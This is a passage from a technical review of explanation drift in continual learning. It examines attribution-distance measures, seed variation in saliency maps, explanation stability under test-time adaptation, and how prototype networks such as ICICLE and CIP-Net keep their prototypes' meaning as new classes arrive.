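| Pooled ED, blocks of two pixels, normalized | above 0 | 0 |
| 1 − rank correlation (Dhayalkar) | 1.33 | 0 |
| Total plus shares (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | 2 |

ED is sensitive to the scale of a network's outputs. Doubling all of the class scores doubles the attributions without changing any predictions, yet ED registers this as drift. ED also equals K times the squared difference in average positive attribution, so it tends to be larger for inputs with more features. ED values from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

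Cossu and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with two replay methods on three datasets: Split MNIST (handwritten digits), Split CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a set of synthetic speech commands. The two image datasets have ten classes each, which the networks learned two at a time. Each replay method stored 300 old examples. Experience replay keeps a balanced sample, while gradient-based sample selection (GSS) picks examples intended to stop the loss on old data from rising.

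After all training had finished, they explained 50 test examples from each of the first two classes, which were the most exposed to forgetting. They computed attributions with GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the input and some reference inputs. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the input features.

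They tested four networks on the speech data: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an echo-state network, a random oscillators network and a one-dimensional convolutional network. Training adjusts all the weights in the LSTM, including the recurrent ones that carry information from one time step to the next. In the echo-state and random oscillators networks, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer.

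These are the GradientSHAP results for the first class. Each cell gives plain fine-tuning, then experience replay, then GSS.

| Network and data | Accuracy, all classes | ED | Pooled ED (blocks of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, digits | 0.20 / 0.85 / 0.78 | 7.51 / 4.06 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Convolutional, photographs | 0.19 / 0.51 / 0.33 | 128.52 / 0.01 / 6.65 | 0.28 / 0.26 / 0.36 |
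| LSTM, speech | 0.18 / 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.38 / 0.82 / 1.47 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Echo-state, speech | 0.18 / 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.00032 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.14 |
| Random oscillators, speech | 0.19 / 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.02 / 0.001 | 0.26 / 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Convolutional, speech | 0.18 / 0.92 / 0.85 | 8.21 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.11 / 0.21 |

Accuracy doesn't determine ED. With experience replay, the LSTM reached 0.90 accuracy with an ED of 0.82, while the echo-state network reached 0.94 with an ED of 0.00032. The ratio between these EDs, about 2,500, is unusually large. With DeepLIFT it was about 10, and when Cossu and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, the echo-state network's ED rose to 0.0021.

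### Does replay keep explanations close to the offline model's?

Cossu and colleagues conclude that replay generally aligns a network's explanations with those of the offline model. Their results support this as a tendency, with many exceptions. ED was higher with replay than with plain fine-tuning in 10 of 48 comparisons, which cover both explanation techniques, both classes, both replay methods and all six networks. Pooled ED, with blocks of four, was higher with replay in 11 comparisons and tied in 2.

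They describe the exceptions as cases where the best replay method does about as well as plain fine-tuning, but replay did worse in some of them. For the LSTM in the table, ED was 0.38 without replay and at least 0.82 with it. For the convolutional network on the second speech class, ED was 2.30 without replay, 3.73 with experience replay and 10.47 with GSS. But the LSTM exceptions occur only with GradientSHAP. With DeepLIFT, replay lowered the LSTM's ED in all four comparisons.

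The LSTM result also casts doubt on ED. After plain fine-tuning, the LSTM was only 18% accurate, yet its explanations were closer to the offline model's by ED than those of the version that was 90% accurate. A model that has lost most of its ability can still produce a map with roughly the right total.

For the photographs, by contrast, ED overstates how much experience replay helped. Replay cut ED from 128.52 to 0.01, but pooled ED, which removes scale, only fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Replay had restored the total amount of positive attribution while barely changing how well its distribution matched the offline model's.

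Some of the improvement in ED probably comes from the old classes' scores recovering, since completeness ties the sum of the attributions to the score. The saliency maps from the digit experiment are consistent with this. For images of 0 and 1, the fine-tuned network produced strong positive attributions towards 8 and 9, the last digits it had learned, and weak ones towards the correct digits.

An appendix tests a third measure, which compares the maps pixel by pixel. On this measure, replay did worse than plain fine-tuning in 25 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one, so its benefit disappears. Cossu and colleagues argue that the measure is too noisy to be useful, because swapping the values of neighbouring pixels would produce a large difference without changing the overall pattern. That objection is reasonable, but they also cite the measure's failure to show the effect seen with the other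 two as evidence against it. A better test would check whether a measure gives low values for two models that ought to agree.

### How much do two offline models differ?

Two offline models trained on the same data with different random seeds are the most obvious pair that ought to agree. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, neither of which should matter to a user. If their explanations already differ greatly, we can learn little about continual learning from a large distance between a continual model and one offline model.

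Suppose an offline model's attribution for one block of pixels is μ plus random variation with variance σ², depending on the seed. Sequential training shifts the average by δ and leaves the variance the same. The expected squared differences are then

continual against offline: δ² + 2σ²
offline against offline: 2σ²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves δ², the effect of learning in sequence. CLEX measures only the first. Its appendix reports how much ED varies across three seeds for some experiments, but it never compares one offline model with another. The LSTM's pooled ED of 0.52 could therefore be mostly δ² or mostly 2σ².

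This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that fully trained recurrent networks are especially prone to explanation drift. In an echo-state network, training adjusts only the output layer, so two runs with the same fixed recurrent weights should reach similar solutions, whereas two LSTMs can differ in every layer. The echo-state network's pooled ED was only 0.10 after plain fine-tuning, even though it had forgotten nearly everything. This suggests that its low values come partly from its design, not just from successful retention. There is also some evidence that trained recurrent networks really do drift, since Si and Qin found that the timing of recurrent units' responses was especially changeable, even with replay protecting the old tasks. Comparing offline-trained networks of the same type with each other would show how much design and drift each contribute.

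Other researchers have measured seed-to-seed differences outside continual learning. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks on each of two image datasets and 500 on each of five tabular ones for each kind of random variation they studied. They compared gradient-based saliency maps across networks, using maps of different inputs in the same network as a baseline.

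On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, maps of the same picture from two networks with different seeds had an average structural similarity of 0.25, where 1 means identical. Maps of different pictures from the same network scored 0.50. By this measure, changing the seed altered the map more than changing the picture did, although the two effects were equal by ordinary correlation. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, changing the picture had the larger effect, with a similarity of 0.82 across seeds and 0.18 across pictures. Seed noise evidently has to be measured separately for each dataset.

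Black and colleagues found that removing a single training example and retraining was enough to change the Fashion-MNIST maps, which had a structural similarity of 0.62. On a German credit application dataset, models with similar accuracy agreed on fewer than two of their five most important features, on average.

Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. For example, given a classifier that separates ducks from gulls, we can build a second one from any bounded, continuous function g with well-defined slopes. We add a constant to g in each region the first classifier labels "duck" to make it positive there, and subtract a constant in each "gull" region to make it negative. The sign of the new function gives the same labels as the first classifier, but its gradients are those of g except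 close to the boundaries, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope. The two classifiers' attributions can differ because their scores differ, even though their labels match.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took another approach. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given explanation. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the two networks is

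C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

averaged over all pairs of networks. A classifier that can only guess gives C = 1, and one that is always right gives C = 0. For feedforward networks on handwritten digits, with Shapley-based explanations, consistency was 0.07, which means the classifier was right about 97% of the time. For a larger network that looked for fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, it was 0.33. Support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94.

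A classifier can exploit a small but consistent difference between explanations, perhaps only a slight change in scale on a few pixels, so these figures don't measure how far apart the explanations were. The digit experiment is the closest available match to the CLEX set-up, with the same data, a similar network and a related explanation technique. But Watson and colleagues did not calculate ED, so their result can't be subtracted from the CLEX values.

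### Noise from the explanation method

Differences between seeds could also come from the explanation method. For each of several online courses, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. It then ran the explanation method on one network five times with different seeds. Changing the network's seed changed the importance scores much more than changing the explanation method's seed, which had almost no effect in two courses.

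In one test, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) removes explainer noise by using a deterministic explainer, which always returns the same explanation for the same model. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty strength. Any difference between two explanations must therefore come from the penalty setting. Continual-learning studies could also use a deterministic explainer to remove this noise.

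Coarser explanations tend to be more stable. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), independently trained copies of the same network gave considerably different maps. Across networks of different designs, the most similar results came from Grad-CAM, which produces a blurry map from one of the network's internal layers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks them by attribution. The correlations between its models' rankings stayed stable across seeds, although attribution maps can vary with the seed. This supports CLEX's use of blocks instead of single pixels.

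Blurring can also make explanations look more stable than the models are. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared networks trained on separate halves of a sample of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that smoothing made their maps more similar even though it didn't change the networks. Its subtitle describes a trade-off between stability and fidelity. A drift study that reports only heavily smoothed maps could miss a change in the highlighted area from a bird's bill to its eye.

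The reference should also be the same kind of model as the one under test. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictions on 24 datasets. Attributions agreed strongly within a class of models, such as tree-based ones, but much less between classes, such as trees and linear models. CLEX meets this condition by giving the offline model the same architecture. But Watson and colleagues found low consistency for neural networks, so a comparison between seeds is still needed when the architecture is shared. Sparse autoencoders also depend on their seeds.

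### Measurements since CLEX

More recent studies have mostly measured drift against an earlier version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that, by this measure, combining replay with distillation barely reduced drift. Learning without Forgetting even did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, with drift of 0.842 against 0.813 on video clips and 0.513 against 0.487 on human activities.

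These results seem to conflict with CLEX's more favourable findings on replay, but the two comparisons use different reference models. An offline model has learned all the classes, so its explanations may rightly differ from those of a model that had learned only the first few. A continual model's explanations could therefore move away from its earlier ones and towards the offline model's at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' fixed list of competing classes makes this less likely. Running both comparisons on the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

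The largest benchmark so far concerns test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model adjusts itself to new, unlabelled data. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,958 adaptations, covering 17 methods (including a control without adaptation), five network designs and two collections of tissue images. The labels didn't change, but the images came from different hospitals or patient groups.

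The Explanation Stability Index (ESI) compares the saliency maps of the original and adapted models. It averages six scores: structural similarity, cosine similarity, rank correlation, the overlap of the top 20% of pixels, and two measures of the distance between distributions, reversed so that higher means more stable. An ESI of 1 means the map is unchanged. Unrelated maps should score above 0, because the index rescales rank correlation so that no correlation counts as 0.5.

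The choice of adaptation method had a large effect on drift. CoTTA and RoTTA, two methods for continual adaptation, ranked last for stability, with average ESIs of 0.900 and 0.903. Two simpler methods had lower averages, 0.786 and 0.849, but ranked better because their drift was concentrated in convolutional networks. Stronger adaptation also caused more drift. When one method took 8 update steps instead of 1, ESI fell from 0.890 to 0.864.

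Average ESI was 0.81 and 0.90 for the two convolutional networks and at least 0.997 for the three transformer-based ones. This doesn't show that transformers have more stable explanations, because Bahumanya and colleagues let the adaptation methods adjust only each transformer's final normalization layers and output layer, while adaptation affected features throughout the convolutional networks. They acknowledge that this limited how much the transformers could change.

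T3A leaves the backbone unchanged and replaces the output layer's class weights with templates built from new images. Its ESI was a perfect 1.000, yet the model became much less accurate and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Across the benchmark, accuracy stayed stable while confidence became much less reliable in 54 cases, and 51 of them came from T3A or LAME, another method with an ESI of 1.000.

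Bahumanya and colleagues take this as evidence that stable explanations don't guarantee good predictions, but there may be a simpler reason for the perfect scores. Their main explanation technique, Integrated Gradients, satisfies completeness, so a substantial change in the explained score should normally change the map. Maps that never changed were probably still explaining the original network's output, not the adjusted prediction that the user would receive.

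The benchmark's control runs, with no adaptation, also scored exactly 1. This confirms that the measurement adds no noise, but it doesn't show how much a harmless update would move the maps, so it is hard to judge whether an ESI of 0.90 is a large change. The team could estimate this with a placebo update, continuing to train the old model on its old data in a new random order. Any drift beyond the placebo's could then be attributed to the new data or the adaptation method. Comparing two networks trained from scratch would set too loose a standard, because an adapted network starts from the original's weights.

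## Can prototypes keep their meaning as new classes arrive?

Because prototypes are part of the classifier, training on warblers can change both the prediction for a duck and its explanation. The old explanation stays valid only if each duck prototype keeps responding to the same thing.

### "This looks like that"

ProtoPNet, the 2019 model that established this design, compares patches of a photograph with learned patterns. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, adapt it to continual learning. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

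1. The backbone turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. In their experiments the grid is 7 × 7.
2. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors in the same feature space. The network scores the similarity of every patch to every prototype, which gives one similarity map per prototype.
3. The network keeps only the highest score in each map.
4. The output layer adds up these scores for each species. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

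During training, one extra loss term pulls patches towards the prototypes of the right species, and another pushes them away from the prototypes of other species. Training also replaces each prototype at regular intervals with the nearest patch from a training photograph. The team can then show that patch to a user as the explanation, for example that this bill looks like that bill.

Let d be the squared distance between a patch's feature vector and a prototype. Their similarity is

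sim = log((d + 1) / (d + η))

where η is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoTTA*, use η = 0.0001. A perfect match then scores about 9.21, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows.

### How an unchanged prototype can drift

Suppose the bill in a duck photograph lies at d = 0.1 from a duck-bill prototype, giving a similarity of log(1.1/0.1001), or about 2.40. The classifier then trains on warblers, which changes the backbone. Even if the prototype's vector hasn't moved, the backbone may now place the same bill at d = 0.6. The similarity falls to log(1.6/0.6001), or about 0.98, so the prototype contributes less than half as much to the duck score as before. If a patch of water is now closer to the prototype than the bill is, the explanation will highlight the water.

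Good matches are the most vulnerable because the similarity curve is steepest near zero distance. Moving a patch from d = 0.1 to d = 0.6 lowers its similarity about twenty times as much as moving it from d = 2.0 to d = 2.5, which lowers it by 0.07.

A prototype's meaning therefore depends on which image patches the backbone places near its vector, and this set can change whenever the backbone does. The picture users see is one of these patches, chosen when the prototype was trained. A team could run it through the new backbone to check whether it still belongs to the set, but a strict exemplar-free rule would forbid keeping it because it comes from an old photograph.

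### How ICICLE holds prototypes in place

ICICLE, an exemplar-free method, starts by giving each task its own prototype layer. When warblers arrive, the network gains ten new prototypes for each new species, and the duck prototypes stay in their own layer. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest. ProtoPNet adjusts its negative weights in a final stage of training, but in a sequence of tasks this produced strong, unbalanced negative connections between old and new species. Removing the negative weights also makes the explanations easier to read, since each prototype can only count in favour of a species.

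Separate layers don't protect the shared backbone, so ICICLE adds a penalty on changes in similarity. The old and new versions of the model process the same photograph, and the penalty for a prototype is

L = Σᵢⱼ |sim_old(i, j) − sim_new(i, j)| · Sᵢⱼ

where (i, j) is a location in the grid. The mask S is 1 at the locations that best match the prototype and 0 elsewhere. The best setting kept just one location out of 49, which leaves the network free to change how it represents the rest of the photograph.

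Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the feature vectors or in their distances from the prototypes. With four tasks, task-aware accuracy was 0.507 when they penalized changes in features, 0.535 for distances and 0.559 for similarities. The shape of the similarity curve probably explains this order. A patch far from every old prototype can move a long way without changing its similarity much, so the similarity penalty hardly restricts it.

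The penalty shares a weakness with Learning without Forgetting. All the photographs come from the current task, so the penalty compares how the duck-bill prototype responds to warblers before and after the update. This protects the prototype's response to ducks only to the extent that the backbone processes ducks and warblers similarly.

In a third change, ICICLE starts new prototypes near existing ones. It runs the new photographs through the network, keeps the half of the patches most similar to existing prototypes, and clusters them. The cluster centres are the starting points for the new prototypes. A warbler-wing prototype therefore starts near the older wing prototypes, and training only has to capture the differences. This raised task-aware accuracy from 0.559 with random starting points to 0.654. Starting from the patches least similar to old prototypes gave 0.592, and some of the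 resulting prototypes represented backgrounds.

The last change corrects the bias towards recent tasks. As the backbone changes, similarities to old prototypes fall, so the model tends to predict new species instead of old ones. After the final task, ICICLE adds a constant to the scores of each earlier task, chosen so that the predictions for 10% of the final task's photographs switch to a species from that earlier task. Those photographs show species from the final task, so the method deliberately gives up some accuracy on new species to recover old ones. In one run with four tasks, task-agnostic accuracy on the first task rose from 0.028 to 0.233, while accuracy on the last fell from 0.575 to 0.486. The average rose slightly, from 0.335 to 0.350.

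The constant also weakens the explanation. Before the correction, a duck's score was the sum of its similarities to duck prototypes, each of which the network could locate in the photograph. Afterwards, part of the score comes from the constant, which corresponds to nothing in the photograph. An explanation that shows only the matching patches therefore leaves out the constant, even though it may have decided the prediction.

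### What ICICLE preserved

Rymarczyk and colleagues call explanation drift "interpretability concept drift" (ICD). They define it as the average change in similarity across the whole map:

ICD = average over (i, j) of |sim_old(i, j) − sim_new(i, j)|

This is the penalty without the mask. Averaging can hide the changes that matter most, because the classifier uses only the highest similarity in each map. In the duck example, the bill's similarity fell by 1.42. If the other 48 locations didn't change, ICD would be 0.03. Changes of 0.03 at every background location would give about the same ICD but have almost no effect on the prediction.

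The paper's main results use a different measure, the overlap between a prototype's similarity map when the network first learned it and its maps after later tasks. An overlap of 1 means the highlighted region didn't move. The experiments used CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and a ResNet-34 backbone already trained on other images. Each accuracy cell in the table gives task-aware, then task-agnostic accuracy. The overlaps come from the four-task experiment.

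| Method | Mean overlap | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.229 / 0.177 | 0.129 / 0.072 | 0.147 / 0.044 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.334 | 0.445 / 0.213 | 0.288 / 0.095 | 0.188 / 0.046 |
| Frozen backbone | 1 (by design) | 0.560 / 0.309 | 0.531 / 0.115 | 0.452 / 0.078 |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 0.654 / 0.350 | 0.602 / 0.185 | 0.497 / 0.099 |
| Joint training on all tasks | not applicable | 0.858 / 0.499 | 0.905 / 0.196 | 0.935 / 0.148 |

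ICICLE kept the similarity maps far more stable than the other methods that continued to train the backbone, and it had the highest accuracy of the sequential methods in the table. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised task-aware accuracy from 0.216 to 0.559 in the four-task experiment. The method also worked on 196 car models and with a different prototype network, TesNet, where it reached 0.746, compared with 0.648 for the best alternative.

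Freezing the backbone preserves prototypes perfectly, because nothing that affects them can change. It also kept task-aware accuracy on the first 50 species at 0.806, while ICICLE's fell to 0.523. But on the three later tasks, the frozen network reached 0.455 to 0.517, compared with 0.663 to 0.723 for ICICLE. A team that cares most about its original species might reasonably choose to freeze.

ICICLE's prototypes for the first task kept an average overlap of 0.705, yet the network lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on those species. Overlap measures where a prototype responds but not how strongly. A duck-bill prototype can keep responding to the bill while its similarity falls so low that the network chooses a gull or another duck. The same distinction between magnitude and location separated ED from pooled ED.

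Task-agnostic accuracy in the longer sequences seems to be low because scores are hard to compare across separate prototype layers, a problem that preventing drift would not solve. Forgetting is probably not the main reason, since joint training, which had access to all the data, reached only 0.196 with ten tasks, barely above ICICLE's 0.185. The jointly trained network could still recognize the species within each task, with a task-aware accuracy of 0.905.

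Training on a small store of photographs can also outperform ICICLE. GDumb, a deliberately simple method, trains a fresh model on the stored examples alone. With ten photographs per species, its task-agnostic accuracy over four tasks was 0.488, compared with 0.350 for ICICLE. But a fresh model has new prototypes, so a user who had learned what the old ones meant would have to learn the new ones.

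### CIP-Net's shared prototypes

ICICLE's prototype layers keep growing, and it can't use a wing prototype learned from ducks to recognize a warbler. *CIP-Net* (Di Valerio, Proietti et al., 2025) replaces the separate layers with one fixed pool of prototypes that all species share.

CIP-Net builds on PIP-Net, in which each prototype is a channel of the backbone's last layer rather than a separate vector. The layer outputs a grid, and at every location the network converts the channel values into shares that add up to 1. A prototype's presence score is its largest share anywhere in the photograph. The network then combines these presence scores into a score for each species, using weights that can't be negative. Because each prototype is a backbone channel, protecting its meaning requires controlling how the backbone changes.

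For each new task, CIP-Net first trains without labels. It makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by rotating one or changing its colours, and trains the network to activate the same prototypes at matching locations. It then learns to classify the new species while the output weights for old species stay frozen. Both stages include a penalty on changes to the prototypes that earlier tasks used most:

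L_R = Σₜ averageₐ (mₜₐ · ‖f_new,ₐ − f_old,ₐ‖²)

Here t indexes the earlier tasks, and a indexes the prototypes most active in each. The vectors f_new,ₐ and f_old,ₐ are prototype a's features in the current model and in a frozen earlier version, and mₜₐ is its largest weight for any species in task t. A duck-bill prototype that was often active and strongly supported some duck species becomes hard to change, while prototypes that were rarely active can take on new meanings.

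Another penalty, head decorrelation, reduces the dot products between the weight vectors of new and old species, which discourages new species from using the same combinations of prototypes as old ones. This partly works against the purpose of a shared pool. Because no weight can be negative, the dot product of two species' weight vectors is zero only if they have no prototype in common, so full decorrelation would prevent a warbler from using any prototype that a duck uses, even one for a wing. The penalty is weak enough that some sharing can remain.

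CIP-Net also rescales the presence scores and weights so that new species don't win merely because their numbers are larger. On the bird photographs, its accuracies were:

| Setting | 4 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aware | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Task-agnostic | 0.469 | 0.358 | 0.180 |

Task-aware accuracy rises with the number of tasks partly because each task gets easier. The network chooses among 50 species when there are four tasks, but only ten when there are 20. ICICLE's task-aware accuracy still fell. Task-agnostic accuracy, where the network ends up choosing among all 200 species however many tasks there are, fell for both methods.

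Accuracy depends heavily on the stability penalty. Without it, task-aware accuracy over four tasks fell from 0.77 to 0.48, task-agnostic accuracy from 0.47 to 0.27, and accuracy on the first task from 0.83 to 0.14. Removing decorrelation left task-aware accuracy at 0.77 and lowered task-agnostic accuracy to 0.43. Another penalty, meant to make each species rely on fewer prototypes, seems unnecessary, since accuracy was slightly higher without it (0.81 task-aware and 0.50 task-agnostic).

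### Is CIP-Net better at preserving explanations?

CIP-Net's main results use ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent backbone than ICICLE's ResNet-34. Its supplement includes a four-task run with ResNet-34, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Model and backbone | Task-aware | Task-agnostic | First task, task-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICICLE, ResNet-34 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| CIP-Net, ResNet-34 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
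| CIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

With the same backbone, CIP-Net's lead shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2 on both averages. This suggests that the stronger backbone accounts for most of the improvement in the four-task setting, although Di Valerio and colleagues attribute it mainly to reduced forgetting. Results on the first task give their explanation some support, because CIP-Net kept far more of its accuracy there than ICICLE did, but it did worse than ICICLE on the second and third tasks. They also reused settings chosen for ConvNeXt-tiny, so better tuning might increase the lead. The supplement has no ResNet-34 results for 10 or 20 tasks, where CIP-Net's reported lead in task-aware accuracy is largest.

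The evidence on drift is harder to compare. Di Valerio and colleagues show activation maps for several protected prototypes that barely change over four tasks. They also plot the average change in activation since the first task and since the previous one, and report that activations stay mostly stable. But they don't calculate the overlap that Rymarczyk and colleagues used, or apply their own measure to ICICLE. CIP-Net may well preserve explanations better than ICICLE, but the published results aren't enough to establish that.

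The CIP-Net paper shows one protected prototype that drifted, which it describes as rare, and another that responded to the background. It acknowledges that frequently active prototypes may represent common backgrounds such as sky or sea, but notes that a "sea" prototype can help identify seabirds. This is a real problem for a penalty based on frequency. If most early photographs show ducks on ponds, a pond prototype will be among the most active, and CIP-Net will protect it.

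CIP-Net can train without old photographs, but Di Valerio and colleagues' method of showing its prototypes to users needs them. To illustrate a prototype, they search the training photographs for the patches that activate it most. They did this after the last task, using photographs from every task. A team could instead save the patches after each task, but these might go out of date, and an exemplar-free rule might not allow storing them.

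### Letting prototypes follow the features

ICICLE and CIP-Net restrict how the backbone can change around old prototypes. The alternative is to let the backbone change and move the prototypes with it. In the earlier example, the update raised d for the duck's bill from 0.1 to 0.6. If the prototype had moved by the same amount and in the same direction as the bill's feature vector, d would still be 0.1 and the similarity still 2.40. The prototype's values would change, but it would still match the same bill.

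De Lange and Tuytelaars (2020), in *Continual Prototype Evolution*, use this approach in a method called CoPE. Its prototypes are averages for whole classes, not parts of an image, and their purpose is to classify inputs, not to explain the result. After each small batch, CoPE updates a class's prototype p as

p ← αp + (1 − α)p̄

where p̄ is the average feature vector of that class in the batch. It then rescales p to length 1. A value of α close to 1 makes the prototype move slowly, so one unusual batch can't throw it off course. With α = 0.99, for example, the original position still has half its weight after 69 updates.

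A batch of only warblers can't show where ducks have moved, so CoPE also replays stored examples. On small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for an ordinary classifier with the same stored examples. The two also used different training losses, so the moving prototypes may not account for the whole gain.

Without stored examples, a method has to estimate how far the old class averages have moved. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) defines prototype drift as the distance between a stored class average and the true average under the updated backbone. It reports that methods that realign old prototypes consistently outperform those that generate training examples around the old positions. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) measures the same kind of error for 90 old classes after ten tasks,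 and its realignment method had smaller errors than two earlier ones.

This definition of drift suits moving prototypes well. A prototype that moves far but keeps up with its class has zero error, while one that stays still can have a large error. Comparing the prototype vectors directly would wrongly count the first prototype's movement as drift. ICICLE's similarity measure also allows prototypes to move, since it depends on how closely a prototype matches a patch, not on where either one is.

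Letting prototypes follow the features also makes it easier to accept a proper update. If brown gulls start to appear among the white ones, CoPE's gull average will shift towards them, while a penalty like ICICLE's would resist the change. But these methods keep only one average for each class, and an explanation would need separate ones for parts such as the bill and the wing. A moving prototype can also gradually lose its meaning. For example, a bill prototype could drift towards the face without becoming less useful for recognizing ducks. Accuracy wouldn't reveal the change, so a team would have to check the prototype against pictures of bills.

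A newer method, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by attaching a fixed set of learned prototypes to a pretrained backbone that is not updated. With a large backbone, it reached 82.87% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset that is difficult for most prototype networks. The experiments used fixed datasets, not sequences of tasks. In a sequence, the method would avoid drift caused by the backbone, but it could only learn distinctions that the pretrained features already contain. The ICICLE results for freezing show how severe this limitation can be with a smaller backbone.

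### Prototypes that adapt to new conditions or guide replay

Prototypes can also drift when the species stay the same but the photographs change. Abootorabi and colleagues use unlabeled images to adapt trained prototype networks to noise, blur or fog. Their method adjusts a small part of the network so that the prototypes for the predicted species match either clearly or not at all. On corrupted bird photographs, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 60.1%.

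They measure consistency as the cosine similarity between the prototype activations for a clean photograph and for its corrupted version. On the birds, it rose from 88.2% to 91.9%. On images of prostate tissue, however, the unadapted network had the highest consistency (88.8%) but an accuracy of only 31.6%. The adapted versions were less consistent (84.5–87.7%) but more accurate (54–56%). A network can therefore have highly consistent prototype activations and still make many wrong predictions. Cosine similarity also stays the same when all the activations fall by the same proportion, which could matter in a network that has to compare old species with new ones.

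Their second measure, which is more useful, is the share of the strongest prototypes' contribution that comes from prototypes of the correct class. It rose from 70.8% to 82.6% on the birds and from 51.3% to 60.4% on the tissue images, in line with accuracy. It requires correct labels, and it can't detect a duck prototype that has switched from matching bills to matching ponds, because the prototype would still belong to the correct class.

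*ProtoCRL* (Proietti, Wurman and colleagues, 2025) uses prototypes for a different purpose in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It groups similar situations into clusters and treats each cluster's centre as a prototype. It then divides the agent's stored experiences among the clusters, so that rare but important situations, such as reaching a door, come up more often in replay. In the paper, the agent learned three simple grid-world games in sequence.

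With room for 100,000 experiences, ProtoCRL had an average return of −1.74, compared with −5.36 for ordinary replay and −9.66 for replay organized around hand-picked events. Its advantage over ordinary replay was much smaller when averaged over all six orders of the games (−5.91 against −6.20). With room for two million experiences, a method that also learns to simulate its environment did better than ProtoCRL in the original order.

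The clusters corresponded only loosely to events that a person would name. In one of the clearest, about a quarter of the situations involved the key, door or goal of the first game. No single kind of event made up more than half of any cluster. Proietti and colleagues suggest that the clusters may capture finer distinctions, such as the agent's position and direction. They keep updating the clusters during later games but don't measure whether each one keeps its meaning. The results therefore show that prototypes can help an agent remember, but they don't show that its explanations stay stable.

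### Close in feature space, different to the eye

All these methods are designed to preserve similarity as the network computes it, but a user who sees two matched pictures assumes that they are similar in some visible way. These two kinds of similarity can differ even before any continual learning. If the backbone gives a duck's bill and a wet stone nearly the same feature vector, the network will score them as a strong match, which makes no sense to a person. Di Valerio and colleagues list this gap among CIP-Net's limitations, along with vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image.

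Continual learning can widen the gap without triggering a penalty. ICICLE penalizes changes in how an old prototype responds to the new photographs. If none of those photographs contains a wet stone, the backbone could start to place stones near the duck-bill prototype while the penalty stayed at zero, and the user would still see a picture of a bill.

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) find that prototypes often repeat one another. If five of a duck's ten prototypes represent the bill, keeping all ten stable preserves at most six different features. Janusz and colleagues point out that a slight change to an image can activate a different set of prototypes, so some of the drift measured after an update may come from instability that existed before it.

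Tests based on labeled body parts come closer to what a user cares about. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines a stability score using bird photographs with parts labeled by people. For each prototype, it calculates the proportion of test photographs of the right species in which the prototype still points to the same part after noise is added. The score is the average over prototypes. *OPAL* (2026) used this kind of test to compare several prototype networks, and PIP-Net, the basis of CIP-Net, had the highest stability. This is encouraging for CIP-Net, but the test measured stability under noise in the photographs, not under further training.

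A small change would turn the score into a measure of explanation drift. Instead of comparing a clean photograph with a noisy one, a team could compare the old model with the new one on the same photograph:

part stability = share of photographs for which part_old(x) = part_new(x)

Researchers could use the part labels in CUB-200-2011 to score ICICLE, CIP-Net and methods with moving prototypes on whether each prototype keeps matching the same body part. A duck prototype would lose points if it moved from the bill to the wing, but not if it kept matching the bill as the feature space changed. Researchers would also need to report how strongly each prototype responds, because ICICLE's first-task prototypes mostly kept their locations while the network's accuracy on the first-task species fell.

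## Does training a network to keep its saliency maps preserve its reasons?

Most image classifiers have no prototypes, but a team can still compute saliency maps for them after every update. Adding a penalty to the training loss can make the maps for old species change less. It is harder to show that the network still relies on the same evidence, or that the evidence was good in the first place.

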